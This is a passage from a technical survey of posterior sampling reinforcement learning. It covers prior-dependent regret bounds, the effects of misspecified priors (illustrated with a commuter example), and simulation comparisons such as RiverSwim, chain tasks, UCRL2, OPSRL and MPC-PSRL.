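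Under these guarantees, a designer can build little prior knowledge into the algorithms. PSQL starts every action at the highest possible value, and OPSRL-SSP gives all its pseudo-counts to the imaginary state. The proofs rely on these choices for optimism, and an informative prior from earlier tasks would replace them.

### When low regret is the wrong goal

When an agent learns in a simulator, the reward it loses while learning may not matter, and the aim may be to find the best policy in as few episodes as possible. In *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes*, Kone and Jamieson (2026) cite a 2022 result by Wagenmaker and colleagues that no algorithm with low regret can be optimal for finding the best policy in every MDP.

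The reason is that an agent with low regret soon stops taking actions that look inferior, so it remains unsure how bad they are. Suppose the commuter wants to know which of two roads is better, and results vary about equally on both. If she takes the apparently worse road on only 1% of mornings, she needs about 25 times as many mornings to estimate the difference as precisely as she would by splitting her mornings equally between the roads.

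In an MDP, the most informative states may offer no reward. For example, the commuter might be able to learn exactly how often the bridge is open from one visit to an office at the end of a dead-end road. PSRL would never go there, because the trip is not part of the best plan in any MDP it could draw.

Kone and Jamieson's algorithm, PIPS, uses the posterior differently. It first computes the best policy for the average rewards and transition frequencies it has observed. It then draws MDPs from a widened posterior until it finds one in which this policy is not optimal. The agent uses this MDP, called the challenger, to direct exploration towards observations that would show whether the current policy is wrong.

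Kone and Jamieson prove that as the allowed probability of error approaches zero, PIPS needs, to leading order, no more episodes than the theoretical minimum. They assume that rewards are normally distributed and that only one policy is optimal. Because the result is asymptotic, it does not give the number of episodes needed for 95% confidence in a particular task.

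## Proofs about good, weak and wrong priors

Most regret bounds for PSRL are the same for a nearly certain prior as for a very vague one, so they cannot show how much a good prior helps. Because they average over tasks drawn from the prior, they also give little information about wrong priors. A few proofs do depend on what the prior contains.

### How prior variance enters a bound

Li and Luo (2024), in *Prior-dependent analysis of posterior sampling reinforcement learning with function approximation*, proved a bound of this kind for linear-mixture MDPs, which combine known functions using *d* unknown weights at each step. If $\Gamma_h$ is the prior covariance of the weights at step *h*, Bayesian regret over *K* episodes is at most

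$$\sqrt{2dH^3K \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log\det(I + K\Gamma_h)}$$

The log-determinant measures how much the agent still has to learn. It is the sum of log(1 + *Kλ*) over the eigenvalues *λ* of $\Gamma_h$, which are the prior variances in *d* uncorrelated directions. A direction with no prior uncertainty has *λ* = 0 and adds nothing to the sum.

If the weights are uncorrelated and all have variance *v*, the bound simplifies to $dH^2\sqrt{2K\log(1+Kv)}$. With five weights, a horizon of 20 and 1,000 episodes, the largest possible regret is 20,000, and the bound is:

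| Prior standard deviation of each weight | Bound on regret |
|---|---|
| 1 | 235,000 |
| 0.1 | 139,000 |
| 0.01 | 27,600 |
| 0.001 | 2,800 |

The first tenfold cut in standard deviation lowers the bound by only 41%, because the data would soon have removed most of that uncertainty. The last cut lowers it by 90%, because once *Kv* is well below 1, the agent learns little during the run and the bound is nearly proportional to the prior standard deviation. Only the bound in the last row is below 20,000. A guarantee about the first episode alone requires a standard deviation below about 0.007.

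The proof first limits each episode's regret by the posterior variance of the predicted values at the states the agent visits. It then shows that each observation reduces this variance on average. If *x* lists the expected next-state values under the known functions, and σ² is the average variance of the next state's value, the expected covariance after an observation is at most

$$\Gamma - \frac{\Gamma x x^\top \Gamma}{\sigma^2 + x^\top \Gamma x}$$

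With a single weight and *x* = σ² = 1, a variance of 1 falls to at most 0.5, while a variance of 0.01 is only guaranteed to fall to 0.0099. The formula is the same as for Gaussian regression, but here it also gives an upper bound for other priors.

The theorem assumes that the weights at different steps are independent, that the agent knows the rewards, and that the true weights come from the prior. A narrow enough prior makes the bound arbitrarily small, but the guarantee then holds only if the tasks really are that similar. For weights of limited size, Li and Luo also derive a bound that is the same for every prior. Goo and Hong later improved this bound by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$.

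Variance is also an imperfect measure of useful knowledge. An agent may be certain which policy is best, and so have zero regret, while Li and Luo's bound stays above zero because the agent is still unsure about many transition probabilities. Liu and Li (2015) explain in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* that a bound by Russo and Van Roy for bandits depends instead on the entropy of the prior's distribution over which action is best. With ten actions, changing that distribution from equal probabilities to 99% on one action makes the bound about 5.4 times smaller.

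### Structure as prior knowledge

A designer may know which quantities affect one another without knowing any of the probabilities. Suppose ten machines are each either working or broken, and each machine's next condition depends only on its own condition and that of one neighbour. The machines have 1,024 joint states, so a table that ignores this structure has 1,024 × 1,023 free transition probabilities for each action, or more than a million. A model that uses the structure needs only 40 for each action, because each machine needs one probability for each of the four combinations of its own condition and its neighbour's.

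Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, proved that PSRL can take advantage of this. Any algorithm that has to work for all MDPs has regret of at least order $\sqrt{SAT}$ on some of them, so it needs a number of steps proportional to *SA* to guarantee a good policy. If the agent knows how the MDP factors, PSRL's regret grows polynomially with the number of parameters, which can be exponentially smaller than *S* or *A*. In the example, the agent could keep 40 Beta distributions per action and update ten of them at every step. Each local situation occurs in a quarter of all joint states, so what the agent learns about a machine in one state also applies in 255 others. Planning does not necessarily become easier, because with 40 machines the agent would have only 160 probabilities per action to learn, but backward induction would have to cover a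 trillion states.

The knowledge can also take the form of a causal graph, which has arrows from each variable to the variables it affects and determines how the dynamics factor. *Exploiting Causal Graph Priors with Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents C-PSRL, an algorithm that uses such graphs. The designer supplies only part of the graph, and the agent learns the rest along with the probabilities. This is useful in medical treatment, one of the paper's motivating examples, where several of the causal relations that affect a patient are unknown. An agent could instead treat the designer's graph as complete and fixed. One unnecessary arrow for each machine would then raise the number of probabilities from 40 to 80, so the agent would need more data, and a missing arrow would give the true MDP a prior probability of zero.

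In the simplest structured tasks, every observation helps the agent learn about every state. *Thompson Sampling for Learning Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a queue with a single unknown arrival rate, which the agent can learn about at any queue length. UCRL2 would have to learn about each length separately. In a simulation where the arrival rate depended on the queue length through two unknown parameters, posterior sampling had much lower regret than UCRL2 in long runs. However, UCRL2 was not given this structure, so the comparison does not show how much of the advantage came from the sampling itself.

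### The route nobody tries

The commuter who was nearly certain that the bridge is open on only half of all mornings also shows how slowly an agent can correct a wrong prior. The bridge is actually open on 80% of mornings, which makes the lane the better road. Suppose she now gives that rate a 1% chance instead of 0.1%.

She learns nothing about the bridge by taking the highway, so this probability stays at 1% until she first takes the lane. That happens after 100 mornings on average, and by then she has arrived on time about 12 fewer times than if she had taken the lane from the start. Half of all commuters in this position would try the lane within 69 mornings, but 5% would still not have tried it after 300.

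If she finds the bridge open on a trip, the probability rises to 1.6%, and her average wait for the next trip is 63 mornings. If she finds it closed, the probability falls to 0.4%, and the wait is 248 mornings. Since the bridge is open 80% of the time, the expected wait is 0.8 × 63 + 0.2 × 248, which is 100 again. Liu and Li proved the general result that, under posterior sampling, the expected value of 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true model stays the same however much data the agent collects.

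This average is high because a few unlucky commuters wait extremely long. For a commuter who finds the bridge open on exactly 80% of her trips, the waits get shorter:

| Trips by the lane | Probability that the lane is better | Average wait for the next trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 mornings |
| 10 | 6.5% | 15 |
| 20 | 32% | 3 |
| 30 | 77% | 1.3 |

She would need about 600 mornings to make those 30 trips.

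### Overconfident, too wide, or certain of something false

Priors can be wrong in different ways, and some errors harm performance much more than others. Suppose the commuter has a continuous prior over *p*, the probability that the bridge is open. The true value of *p* is again 0.8, and the lane is better if *p* is above 2/3.

| Prior over *p* | Chance of taking the lane on the first morning | Average wait for the first trip | Trips until the mean favours the lane |
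|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate: Beta(8,2) | 86% | 1.2 mornings | 0 |
| Too wide: Beta(1,1) | 33% | 3 | 3 |
| Overconfident: Beta(50,50) | 0.03% | 3,200 | About 125 |
| Zero probability on the truth: uniform from 0 to 0.6 | 0 | Never | Never |

With the wide prior, she loses most of the jumpstart but very little afterwards. An overly wide prior does more harm in large tasks, where an agent with independent priors has to learn about each state and action separately. She is slow to correct the overconfident prior because she hardly ever collects the data that would contradict it, and each observation changes her mind very little.

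If the prior gives a model zero probability, no data can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability by the likelihood of the data. But the agent won't necessarily keep losing reward. A prior that is uniform from 0.70 to 0.75 also excludes the true value of 0.8, but the commuter would take the lane every morning because it is the better road throughout that range. Something similar seems to have happened in the queue simulation. Its prior covered a grid of 190 parameter pairs. One true parameter was 0.3, but the grid's only values for it were 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 2.0. The true model therefore had zero prior probability, yet posterior sampling still did well, presumably because the best policy for a nearby model was almost the same.

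### How much a low prior probability costs

Dividing a Bayesian regret bound by the true MDP's prior probability can overstate the cost of a poor prior. Liu and Li consider a bandit with two actions and two possible models, where the true model has prior probability *q*. Over *T* decisions, the highest possible regret is of order

$$\sqrt{T/q} \ \text{ when } q \text{ is small}, \qquad \sqrt{(1-q)\,T} \ \text{ when } q \text{ is close to } 1$$

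Lowering *q* 50-fold, from 50% to 1%, therefore multiplies this regret by only about 7. Raising *q* from 90% to 99.9% cuts the regret tenfold. The upper limits assume that no single reward can change the odds between the two models by more than a fixed factor, but the matching lower limits do not.

Their hardest case for a poor prior resembles the untried road. One action has a known average reward of 1/2, and the other is slightly better under the true model and slightly worse under the false one. With *q* = 1% and 10,000 decisions, the difference is 3.5 percentage points in each case. A few tries would reveal a larger difference, and with a smaller one the agent would lose little reward by choosing the worse action.

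The lower limits also hold for larger sets of models, but Liu and Li could not show that the upper limits do. With many models, the highest possible regret for small *q* is between $\sqrt{T/q}$ and $\sqrt{T}/q$, and they conjecture that it is $\sqrt{T/q}$. A Dirichlet prior gives zero probability to any exact set of probabilities, but the agent still learns because each observation also makes similar models more likely. If the models in a continuous set were unrelated, regret could grow in proportion to time.

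This sensitivity may be unavoidable for any method that uses a prior. EXP4, a non-Bayesian algorithm, can use prior probabilities as starting weights, and its known bounds depend on *q* in the same way up to logarithmic factors. Liu and Li conjecture that no algorithm has better worst-case bounds than posterior sampling for any value of *q*, but they also suggest that posterior sampling may explore too little in general. Making it explore more could reduce its sensitivity, but it is not known whether the agent would then keep the full benefit of a good prior.

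### When a grain of truth is enough

Liu and Li's hardest case changes with the number of decisions. The outlook is better if the MDP stays fixed while the agent keeps learning. Gopalan and Mannor study a task that never resets, in which the agent redraws whenever it returns to its starting state. They proved that after some point, with high probability, the number of steps at which the agent departs from the best policy is at most

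$$b + c \log T$$

where *b* and *c* do not depend on *T*. Between 10,000 and 100 million steps, log *T* only doubles.

The prior has to put enough probability near the true model. With a finite set of candidate models, any positive probability on the true one is enough, a condition known as a "grain of truth". The size of this probability can affect *b* but does not appear in the formula for *c*. With a continuous prior, the probability of a small region around the true model must not fall too fast as the region shrinks. For smooth densities, *c* is multiplied by 1 + *a*, where *a* is at most half the number of independent unknown parameters. In Gopalan and Mannor's two-state example with four unknown probabilities, *a* is 1, so *c* doubles.

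The logarithm appears because the posterior probability of a wrong model falls exponentially with the number of observations that count against it. After a number of informative observations proportional to log *T*, this probability is below 1/*T*, and the agent can expect to draw the model at most about once more. Structure speeds up learning because the same observations can count against several wrong models, which makes *c* smaller.

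The proof also requires that the agent keep returning to the starting state, that no single observation count too heavily against a model, and that the posterior probability of the best policy not approach zero when the data are typical. The theorem gives no value for *b* or for the time at which the guarantee begins. For regret in its usual sense, Gopalan and Mannor prove only a rate of about $\sqrt{T}$. Their definition compares the reward actually received with the best long-run average, and chance alone can make even the best policy's reward differ from its average by about that much. *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* (2026) studies guarantees for individual MDPs in tasks with episodes.

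### A slightly wrong prior over many short tasks

An agent that learns its prior from earlier tasks will never get it exactly right, and each new task may be too short for a grain of truth to help. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, calculate the cost. Suppose the tasks come from a distribution *P*, but the agent uses the prior *P′*. Let *R*(*P*, *P′*) be its expected total reward in one task, averaged over tasks from *P*. For posterior sampling,

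$$\big|R(P,P) - R(P,P')\big| \le 2H^2B \cdot \mathrm{TV}(P,P')$$

Here *H* is the total number of decisions in the task, not the length of one episode. *B* is the largest possible difference in average reward between two actions. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *P′* assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical priors and 1 for priors that do not overlap. For example, if *P′* is correct except that it leaves out a type of task that makes up 1% of real tasks, the distance is 0.01.

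The proof compares an agent that uses the correct prior with one that uses the wrong prior:

1. Before each decision, the two posteriors differ by at most 2TV on average, so the agents choose different actions with at most this probability.
2. Over *H* decisions, the chance that they ever choose differently is at most 2*H* × TV.
3. Once they differ, the second agent may lose up to *B* on each decision, or *HB* in total.

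With 20 decisions, *B* = 1 and a distance of 0.01, the probability that the agents differ is at most 40%, and the bound is 8 out of a possible 20. Above a distance of 0.025, the bound exceeds the maximum of 20, so it rules nothing out.

The factor of *H*² in the upper bound cannot be avoided in general. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a task with a very large number of actions, only one of which gives a high reward, and an additional action that reveals which one it is. The correct prior gives the additional action a small probability ε of being the best, so an agent with this prior tries it in a fraction ε of its decisions. The wrong prior gives it no chance of being the best, and an agent with that prior has to search almost blindly. The first agent identifies the high-reward action during the task with a probability of about *H*ε, on average with half its decisions left. Using the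 wrong prior therefore reduces the expected total reward by about *H*²ε/2, a quarter of the upper bound. Most wrong priors at the same distance from the correct one may reduce it far less.

If an agent draws *k* samples and acts on the most favourable one, the bound is *k* times as large. This suggests the optimistic variants of posterior sampling could be more sensitive to a wrong prior.

### From single decisions to MDPs

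The proof doesn't depend on the task being a bandit. Simchowitz and colleagues extend it to environments with states, including hidden ones, so it also covers MDPs, and the formula is the same if rewards are bounded. They warn that in linear control, where losses have no upper limit, a wrong prior can do much more damage by leading the agent into very bad states.

Their posterior sampler redraws before every decision, whereas PSRL keeps one draw for an episode. The theorem should still apply to PSRL if each episode's policy counts as one decision, but this is an inference. For ten episodes of 20 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the original version has *H* = 200 and *B* = 1, so the bound is 80,000 × TV. With whole policies as decisions, *H* = 10 and *B* = 20, and the bound is 4,000 × TV. The largest possible loss is 200 in both cases, so the original bound is informative only when TV is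 below 0.0025, and the second when TV is below 0.05.

Even a total variation distance of 0.05 is a demanding standard for a prior over MDPs. Suppose a task has 50 states and 4 actions, and the prior treats the 200 state-action pairs as independent. If it wrongly excludes 1% of the possibilities for each pair, its distance from the correct prior is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or 0.87. Total variation also does not account for how similar two models are. A prior on a fine grid is at a distance of 1 from any continuous distribution, although an agent might act in almost the same way under both.

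### What the simulations add

The theory suggests that learning a prior accurately enough to guarantee a small loss could take an impractical number of earlier tasks. For independent actions with rewards of 0 or 1, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the number of tasks needed is proportional to $A^2\log(A/\delta)/\mathrm{TV}^2$, where $A$ is the number of actions, $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure, and TV is the total variation distance between the learned and true priors. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 out of 20 requires a distance of 0.00125. With six actions and 95% confidence, that would take over 100 million earlier tasks if the unspecified constant were 1.

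Their simulations needed far fewer tasks. One used bandit tasks with ten decisions each and six actions in two groups of three. The average rewards of the actions within a group had a correlation of 0.9. Agents that learned a prior chose actions at random for part or all of each early task, then used the estimated prior. After 5,000 tasks, an agent that had estimated both the means and the correlations performed nearly as well as one that knew the correct prior. The performance of an agent that estimated only the means, and assumed that the actions were unrelated, levelled off much lower. Learning the prior also worked in a second simulation, where an action's average reward depended on six features that changed at every decision. In both simulations, each point on the learning curves shows the result for the amount of initial exploration that worked best at that point, which favours the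 agents that had to learn the prior.

A third simulation shows that posterior sampling can miss useful exploration even with a correct prior. It had 16 possible types of task, 20 actions and ten decisions per task. Four of the types made up 90% of the tasks. Each type had its own best action, and four other actions gave little reward but helped identify the type. With the correct prior, posterior sampling usually started with one of the four actions most likely to be best, while with a uniform prior it spread its first choice over all 16. It never used the identifying actions under either prior, because they were not the best choice in any type of task. An agent that looked one step ahead used them and got much more reward than posterior sampling with the correct prior.

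The uniform prior in that simulation was a distance of 0.65 from the correct one, so the bound on the loss was 13 times the largest loss possible. The theorem therefore cannot explain how well the agents did.

### Effects at the start, on the way and at the end

The prior alone determines PSRL's behaviour in the first episode, since the agent follows each policy with its prior probability of being best. A small error in the prior can therefore do little harm to jumpstart, averaged over tasks. If the distance between the priors is 0.01, the expected reward in the first episode changes by at most 1% of the range of possible episode rewards. An agent can still start very badly in a particular task that its prior makes unlikely.

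Learning speed is more vulnerable to a bad prior, because the agent may avoid the observations that would correct it. Liu and Li's lower bounds prove that this can happen in MDPs too, since a bandit is an MDP with one state. Their upper bounds cover only two actions and two models, so the claim that regret in larger MDPs grows only like $1/\sqrt{q}$ is an inference.

Gopalan and Mannor's theorem guarantees that the fraction of steps on which the agent departs from the best policy shrinks toward zero, provided that the prior includes the true environment and the theorem's other conditions hold. Under those conditions, a poor prior delays good performance but does not prevent it. If the prior excludes the true environment, the agent may fall short of the best policy permanently, as the commuter's last prior shows, but this does not always happen.

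These results suggest mixing a confident prior with a small share of a broad one. If the commuter gives 90% weight to her overconfident Beta(50,50) and 10% to the uniform prior, her chance of taking the lane on the first morning rises from 0.03% to 3.4%, and the average wait before she first takes it falls from 3,200 mornings to 30. If the bridge is open only half the time, the extra exploration makes her late about one extra time in 200 mornings at first, and less often as she learns. The mixture gives every model at least a tenth of its probability under the broad prior, so if the $1/\sqrt{q}$ rule holds more generally, worst-case regret would be at most about three times the worst-case regret under the broad prior alone.

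## Simulations on a single task

The regret bounds allow almost any performance in the first few thousand episodes, so simulations are needed to show how fast PSRL learns in a small task. The best-known tests compare it with UCRL2 and use priors meant to contain very little knowledge.

### RiverSwim and random MDPs

In RiverSwim, an agent starts at the left end of a row of six states. At every step it can swim left, with the current, or right, against it. Swimming left always succeeds and earns a tiny reward at the left end. Swimming right often fails, but the reward at the right end is 200 times as large. In the usual version of the task, an agent that always swims right takes about 15 steps on average to reach the right end, while an agent that picks its direction at random takes about 735.

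Osband and colleagues ran PSRL and UCRL2 on this task and on random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions, which they drew from PSRL's prior. They tested each with a reset every 20 steps and with no resets. The table shows total regret over 10,000 steps, from 20 runs of each test.

| | PSRL | UCRL2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, with resets | 68.8 | 1,260 | 18 |
| RiverSwim, no resets | 106 | 3,640 | 34 |
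| Random MDPs, with resets | 10,400 | 59,200 | 5.7 |
| Random MDPs, no resets | 7,300 | 113,000 | 15 |

In RiverSwim without resets, the best policy earns an average reward of about 0.43 per step, or roughly 4,290 over the run. PSRL lost about 2.5% of this and UCRL2 lost 85%. An agent that stayed at the left end would have had a regret of about 4,240, so UCRL2 had barely begun to benefit from what it had learned.

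This result concerns learning speed. PSRL must have been close to the best policy for most of the run, but 10,000 steps are too few to show where UCRL2's performance would level off. UCRL2's regret bound guarantees that its average loss eventually shrinks towards zero. Osband and colleagues also tested RiverSwim without resets, in 50 runs of 100,000 steps, and describe PSRL's lead there as "quite extreme".

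The random MDPs are a more favorable test for PSRL because its prior is exactly right. They may also put UCRL2 at a disadvantage, because its confidence limits assume rewards between 0 and 1, and the normal-gamma prior can generate rewards far outside that range. PSRL's regret with resets averages slightly more than 1 per step, which would be impossible if all mean rewards were between 0 and 1.

Osband and colleagues label one plot of PSRL's regret in RiverSwim as a case of a misspecified prior, and conclude that PSRL learns quickly in spite of it. They describe no separate prior for this plot, so the label probably refers to the one they used throughout. That prior fits RiverSwim badly, because it gives every untried action an expected reward of 1, while ten of the task's twelve state-action pairs earn nothing. But overestimating rewards makes the agent try everything, and each try helps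 to correct the estimate. The RiverSwim result therefore provides no evidence about priors like the commuter's overconfident one, which was dangerous because it kept her off the lane.

### How learning time grows with the length of a chain

Osband and Van Roy measured how PSRL's learning time grows with the size of the task. Their task is a chain of *N* states with episodes of *N* steps. The agent starts at the left end, and only the policy of going right at every step has a positive expected reward. They tested chains of 2 to 100 states, using ten random seeds and up to ten million episodes.

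An agent that acts at random can only go right every time by luck, which takes on the order of 2<sup>*N*</sup> episodes in a chain of *N* states. Ten million episodes would be enough for about 23 states, but 100 states would take more than 10<sup>30</sup>.

Osband and Van Roy define learning time as the number of episodes until the average regret per episode since the start falls to 0.1. Because this average includes early failures, an agent that earned nothing for 1,000 episodes and then behaved perfectly would have a learning time of 10,000 if the best policy earned 1 per episode.

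They compared UCRL2 and PSRL with a third algorithm, Gaussian PSRL, which works backwards through the episode using average estimates of the rewards and transitions. At each step, it adds an independent normal error to the value of every action. After *n* visits, this error has a standard deviation of about $(H+1)/\sqrt{n}$, which is roughly the size of error that Osband and Van Roy's proof could not rule out for PSRL.

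The regret bounds lead to a prediction for each algorithm. With *S* = *H* = *N* and two actions, a regret of $\sqrt{HSAT}$ over *K* episodes equals $\sqrt{2N^3K}$, or $\sqrt{2N^3/K}$ per episode. This falls to 0.1 when *K* = 200*N*³, so learning time should grow with the cube of the chain's length. The same calculation for the other two bounds gives higher powers:

| Algorithm | Regret bound, without constants and logarithms | Predicted growth of learning time | Effect of doubling the chain |
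|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | $HS\sqrt{AT}$ | $N^5$ | 32 times as long |
| Gaussian PSRL | $H\sqrt{SAT}$ | $N^4$ | 16 times as long |
| PSRL | $\sqrt{HSAT}$ | $N^3$ | 8 times as long |

The observed learning times matched these predictions almost exactly. In 2017 the bound in the last row was a conjecture, and the experiment was the main evidence for it. The theory does not guarantee such a close match, because the PSRL bounds are upper limits on regret averaged over a prior, and a chain that rewards only one policy is very unusual under the uniform Dirichlet prior that Osband and Van Roy used.

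PSRL and Gaussian PSRL found the best policy in every run at every chain length, so the experiment also shows their final performance. It probably does not show UCRL2's final performance, at least on the longest chains. If learning time grows with the fifth power of length, an algorithm that needs more than 100 episodes to learn a chain of ten states cannot learn a chain of 100 states within ten million episodes.

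### Is UCRL2 a fair opponent?

UCRL2's designers chose its confidence limits to make a worst-case proof work, and the constants are very cautious. In RiverSwim, with the 5% allowance for error that Osband and colleagues used, UCRL2 needs about 300 observations of an action before its limits rule out any probabilities for the next state. Under PSRL's prior, observing a next state once raises its estimated probability from 0.17 to 0.58. Much of the gap over 10,000 steps could therefore come from constants that a practitioner would reduce.

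Osband and Van Roy tested this on the chain by shrinking several algorithms' confidence sets to as little as 1% of their normal size. Smaller sets sometimes reduced regret, but learning time grew at the same rate with the length of the chain. With very small sets, some runs never learned the task. Better-shaped sets also help only partly. Osband and colleagues cite a version of UCRL2 that uses a different measure of distance between distributions. It does better than the original, but its regret in RiverSwim is still orders of magnitude higher than PSRL's. Tuning can therefore improve UCRL2's performance in a small task, but PSRL's advantage should still grow with the size of the task.

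The choice of tasks also favours PSRL over simple methods. RiverSwim and the chain are both hard for an agent that cannot keep going in one direction, and Osband and Van Roy say they made the chain as difficult as possible. In many practical tasks, an agent finds useful rewards sooner.

Another of their experiments does not need this kind of persistence. The agent chooses once between two actions. Each leads at random to one of 2*N* states, half of which have a reward of 1. The first action reaches a rewarding state 50% of the time and the second 60%. Both are equally easy to try, so the only difficulty is estimating a difference of 0.1 in expected reward from noisy data. UCRL2 still did worse as the number of states grew, whether it had to learn the rewards or the transitions. This supports the explanation that its errors add up across states, as they did in the version of the task without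 decisions.

Osband and Van Roy also ran these tests on two other Bayesian algorithms, BEB and BOLT. BEB adds a bonus to actions the agent has rarely tried, and BOLT adds imaginary favourable observations to the data. On the chain, BOLT's learning time grew almost as slowly as PSRL's, although BOLT needs *S* times as much computation. But in tasks with a lot of randomness, BOLT sometimes settled on the wrong action too early and kept choosing it. Both algorithms also did badly with long episodes.

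PSRL also has the advantage of an optimistic prior mean in the 2013 tests. The tests include no agent that starts with the same prior but plans with average estimates instead of random draws, so they cannot show how much of PSRL's exploration comes from the draws.

### Stronger rivals and wider benchmarks

UCRL2 dates from 2010, and later optimistic algorithms are much better. *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Few Samples and Tight Guarantees* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2022) compares PSRL and its own variant, OPSRL, with RLSVI and two versions of UCBVI. One version calculates its bonuses from visit counts alone, and the other also uses the observed variance of the next state's value.

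The task was a grid with 100 states, four actions and 50 steps per episode. Over 10,000 episodes, PSRL and OPSRL had similar regret, and OPSRL had less than RLSVI and both versions of UCBVI. Tiapkin and colleagues suggest that OPSRL did better than UCBVI because a draw from a Dirichlet posterior reflects the whole distribution of observed next states, whereas UCBVI's bonuses use at most that distribution's mean and variance. UCBVI has the best possible worst-case regret rate, so a good rate evidently does not ensure good performance over 10,000 episodes. But this was one task with four random seeds, and the agents knew the rewards in advance.

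Agrawal and colleagues tuned their algorithms more carefully. They compared PSQL, which samples values instead of models, with RLSVI, UCBQL (an optimistic form of Q-learning) and Staged-RandQL (which randomises its learning rates). The tasks were ten random chains with 7 to 14 states and ten random 4 × 4 grids with holes to avoid. Every algorithm was sensitive to the size of its bonuses or noise, so they adjusted these for the tasks. They also started PSQL and UCBQL with the same optimistic value estimates. The simple version of PSQL had the lowest regret, and UCBQL had the highest.

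Conservative constants cannot explain that result, since UCBQL's bonuses were tuned too. Tuning also made PSQL very different from the algorithm in the proof. For 32-step episodes, the theoretical version starts with a standard deviation of about 45 times the largest possible value, while the tuned version starts with 0.14 times that value. The chains were also fairly easy to explore. An agent that moved at random would reach the goal in about 38% of episodes on the shortest chain and 2% on the longest. The experiment did not include PSRL, so it supports posterior sampling in general more than PSRL in particular.

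Different authors choose different tasks, which makes it hard to combine such results. Conserva and Rauber (2022), in *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes*, created a benchmark called Colosseum to address this. They distinguish two reasons why an MDP can be hard:

- Some states may be difficult to reach. The diameter measures this as the expected number of steps between the two states that are furthest apart, if the agent takes the best route.
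- It may be difficult to work out a good policy from the data. One partial measure is how much the value of the next state varies after a single action.

RiverSwim and the chain are hard mainly because the agent struggles to reach the reward, while choosing between two actions with success rates of 50% and 60% is hard because the outcomes are noisy. Conserva and Rauber selected environments that differ widely on two measures of hardness and used them to test five algorithms with theoretical guarantees. The algorithms performed worse in the environments that scored as harder. However, nearly all existing measures based on values ignore how noisy the rewards are, although noisier rewards take more observations to estimate.

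If PSRL performed better across a benchmark like this, that would be much stronger evidence than any number of runs in a six-state environment. The results would also show whether PSRL is better at reaching distant states, at learning from noisy data, or at both.

### MPC-PSRL in continuous control

In continuous tasks, the agent has to approximate both the posterior and the planning. Fan and Ming (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Posterior Sampling*, introduced an algorithm for this, MPC-PSRL. After a first episode of random actions, it repeats the following steps:

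1. It trains neural networks to predict the reward and the change in the state.
2. It treats the output of each network's last hidden layer as a list of features and fits a Bayesian linear regression to them, with a Gaussian prior centred on zero.
3. It draws one set of regression weights for the rewards and one for the transitions, and keeps both for a whole episode.
4. At each step, it searches for a good sequence of actions under the drawn model, takes the first action, and then searches again from the new state.

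The last step is model-predictive control, the "MPC" in the name. In Pusher, one of the test tasks, the agent tries 500 sequences of 25 actions, keeps the best 50, and generates new sequences similar to those, for up to five rounds. This lets the agent plan without a table, but only 25 steps ahead in an episode of 150. Even if a draw contains a large reward 60 steps away, the agent has no reason to head for it unless it finds smaller rewards on the way. Keeping the draw for a whole episode therefore does less for deep exploration than it does in a small MDP.

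Fan and Ming tested four tasks with five trials each. The agent balances a pole in Cartpole and swings one up in Pendulum, and these tasks have only three or four state variables. Reacher and Pusher use a simulated robot arm with seven joints and have 17 and 20 state variables. Two of the algorithms used for comparison, PETS and MBPO, also learn models. PETS uses an ensemble of neural networks with the same planning method but must be given the reward function, while MBPO trains a policy on short runs simulated by an ensemble. The table shows the average number of episodes each algorithm took to converge.

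| | MPC-PSRL | PETS | MBPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, rewards known | 20.2 | 26.2 | 34.6 |
| Pusher, rewards known | 146.6 | 193.4 | 209.4 |
| Reacher, rewards learned | 29.8 | – | 54.2 |
| Pusher, rewards learned | 151.6 | – | 225.0 |

MPC-PSRL needed about a quarter fewer episodes than PETS and 30–45% fewer than MBPO. Having to learn the rewards made little difference in Pusher but increased learning time in Reacher by almost half. Model-free algorithms, which learn values and a policy directly, took around 1,000 episodes in both tasks.

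The main benefit of MPC-PSRL was that it reached its final performance sooner. The final levels differed much less between algorithms. When the rewards were known, MPC-PSRL ended at a higher level than PETS and MBPO in Reacher and at a similar level in Pusher. When it had to learn the rewards, it ended at about the same level as Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a strong model-free algorithm. Unusually for this literature, the runs were long enough to show where performance settled.

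The benefit also depended on the task. In noise-free versions of Cartpole and Pendulum with known rewards, all the model-based algorithms performed about equally well. MPC-PSRL was clearly better only after Fan and Ming added random noise to the movements and rewards.

Fan and Ming attribute the improvement over PETS to a better model of uncertainty, since both algorithms use the same planning method. However, the two algorithms differ in how they use uncertainty as well as in how they represent it. Comparing MPC-PSRL with a version that plans with average weights, or one that draws new weights at every step, would show how much posterior sampling contributes.

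MPC-PSRL took about four hours to compute 150,000 steps, compared with three for PETS and MBPO and one for SAC. It can still finish first because it converges in far fewer steps. At a constant speed, its 151.6 episodes of Pusher would take about 36 minutes, while SAC's 1,000 episodes take an hour. Fan and Ming warn that this kind of planning might fail in tasks with more dimensions, and suggest learning a policy instead.

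Another drawback of MPC-PSRL is that it recalculates the features of every past observation after each episode, because the networks have changed. *Posterior Coreset Construction with Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also combines PSRL with model-predictive control, but compresses the data used to compute the posterior into a smaller representative set.

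*Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) describes a method for robots that samples policies, as PSRL does, but uses no model of the environment. A network turns camera images and a written instruction, or prompt, into movements. Different wordings of the prompt lead to different behaviour, so choosing a prompt at random also chooses a policy. A second model, which can interpret images and text, then uses the results to revise the distribution over prompts. The paper explicitly draws the parallel with PSRL, but the second model does not apply Bayes' rule to a stated prior, so PSRL's guarantees do not carry over. The robot can also explore only behaviour that some prompt can produce.

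### PSDRL in Atari games

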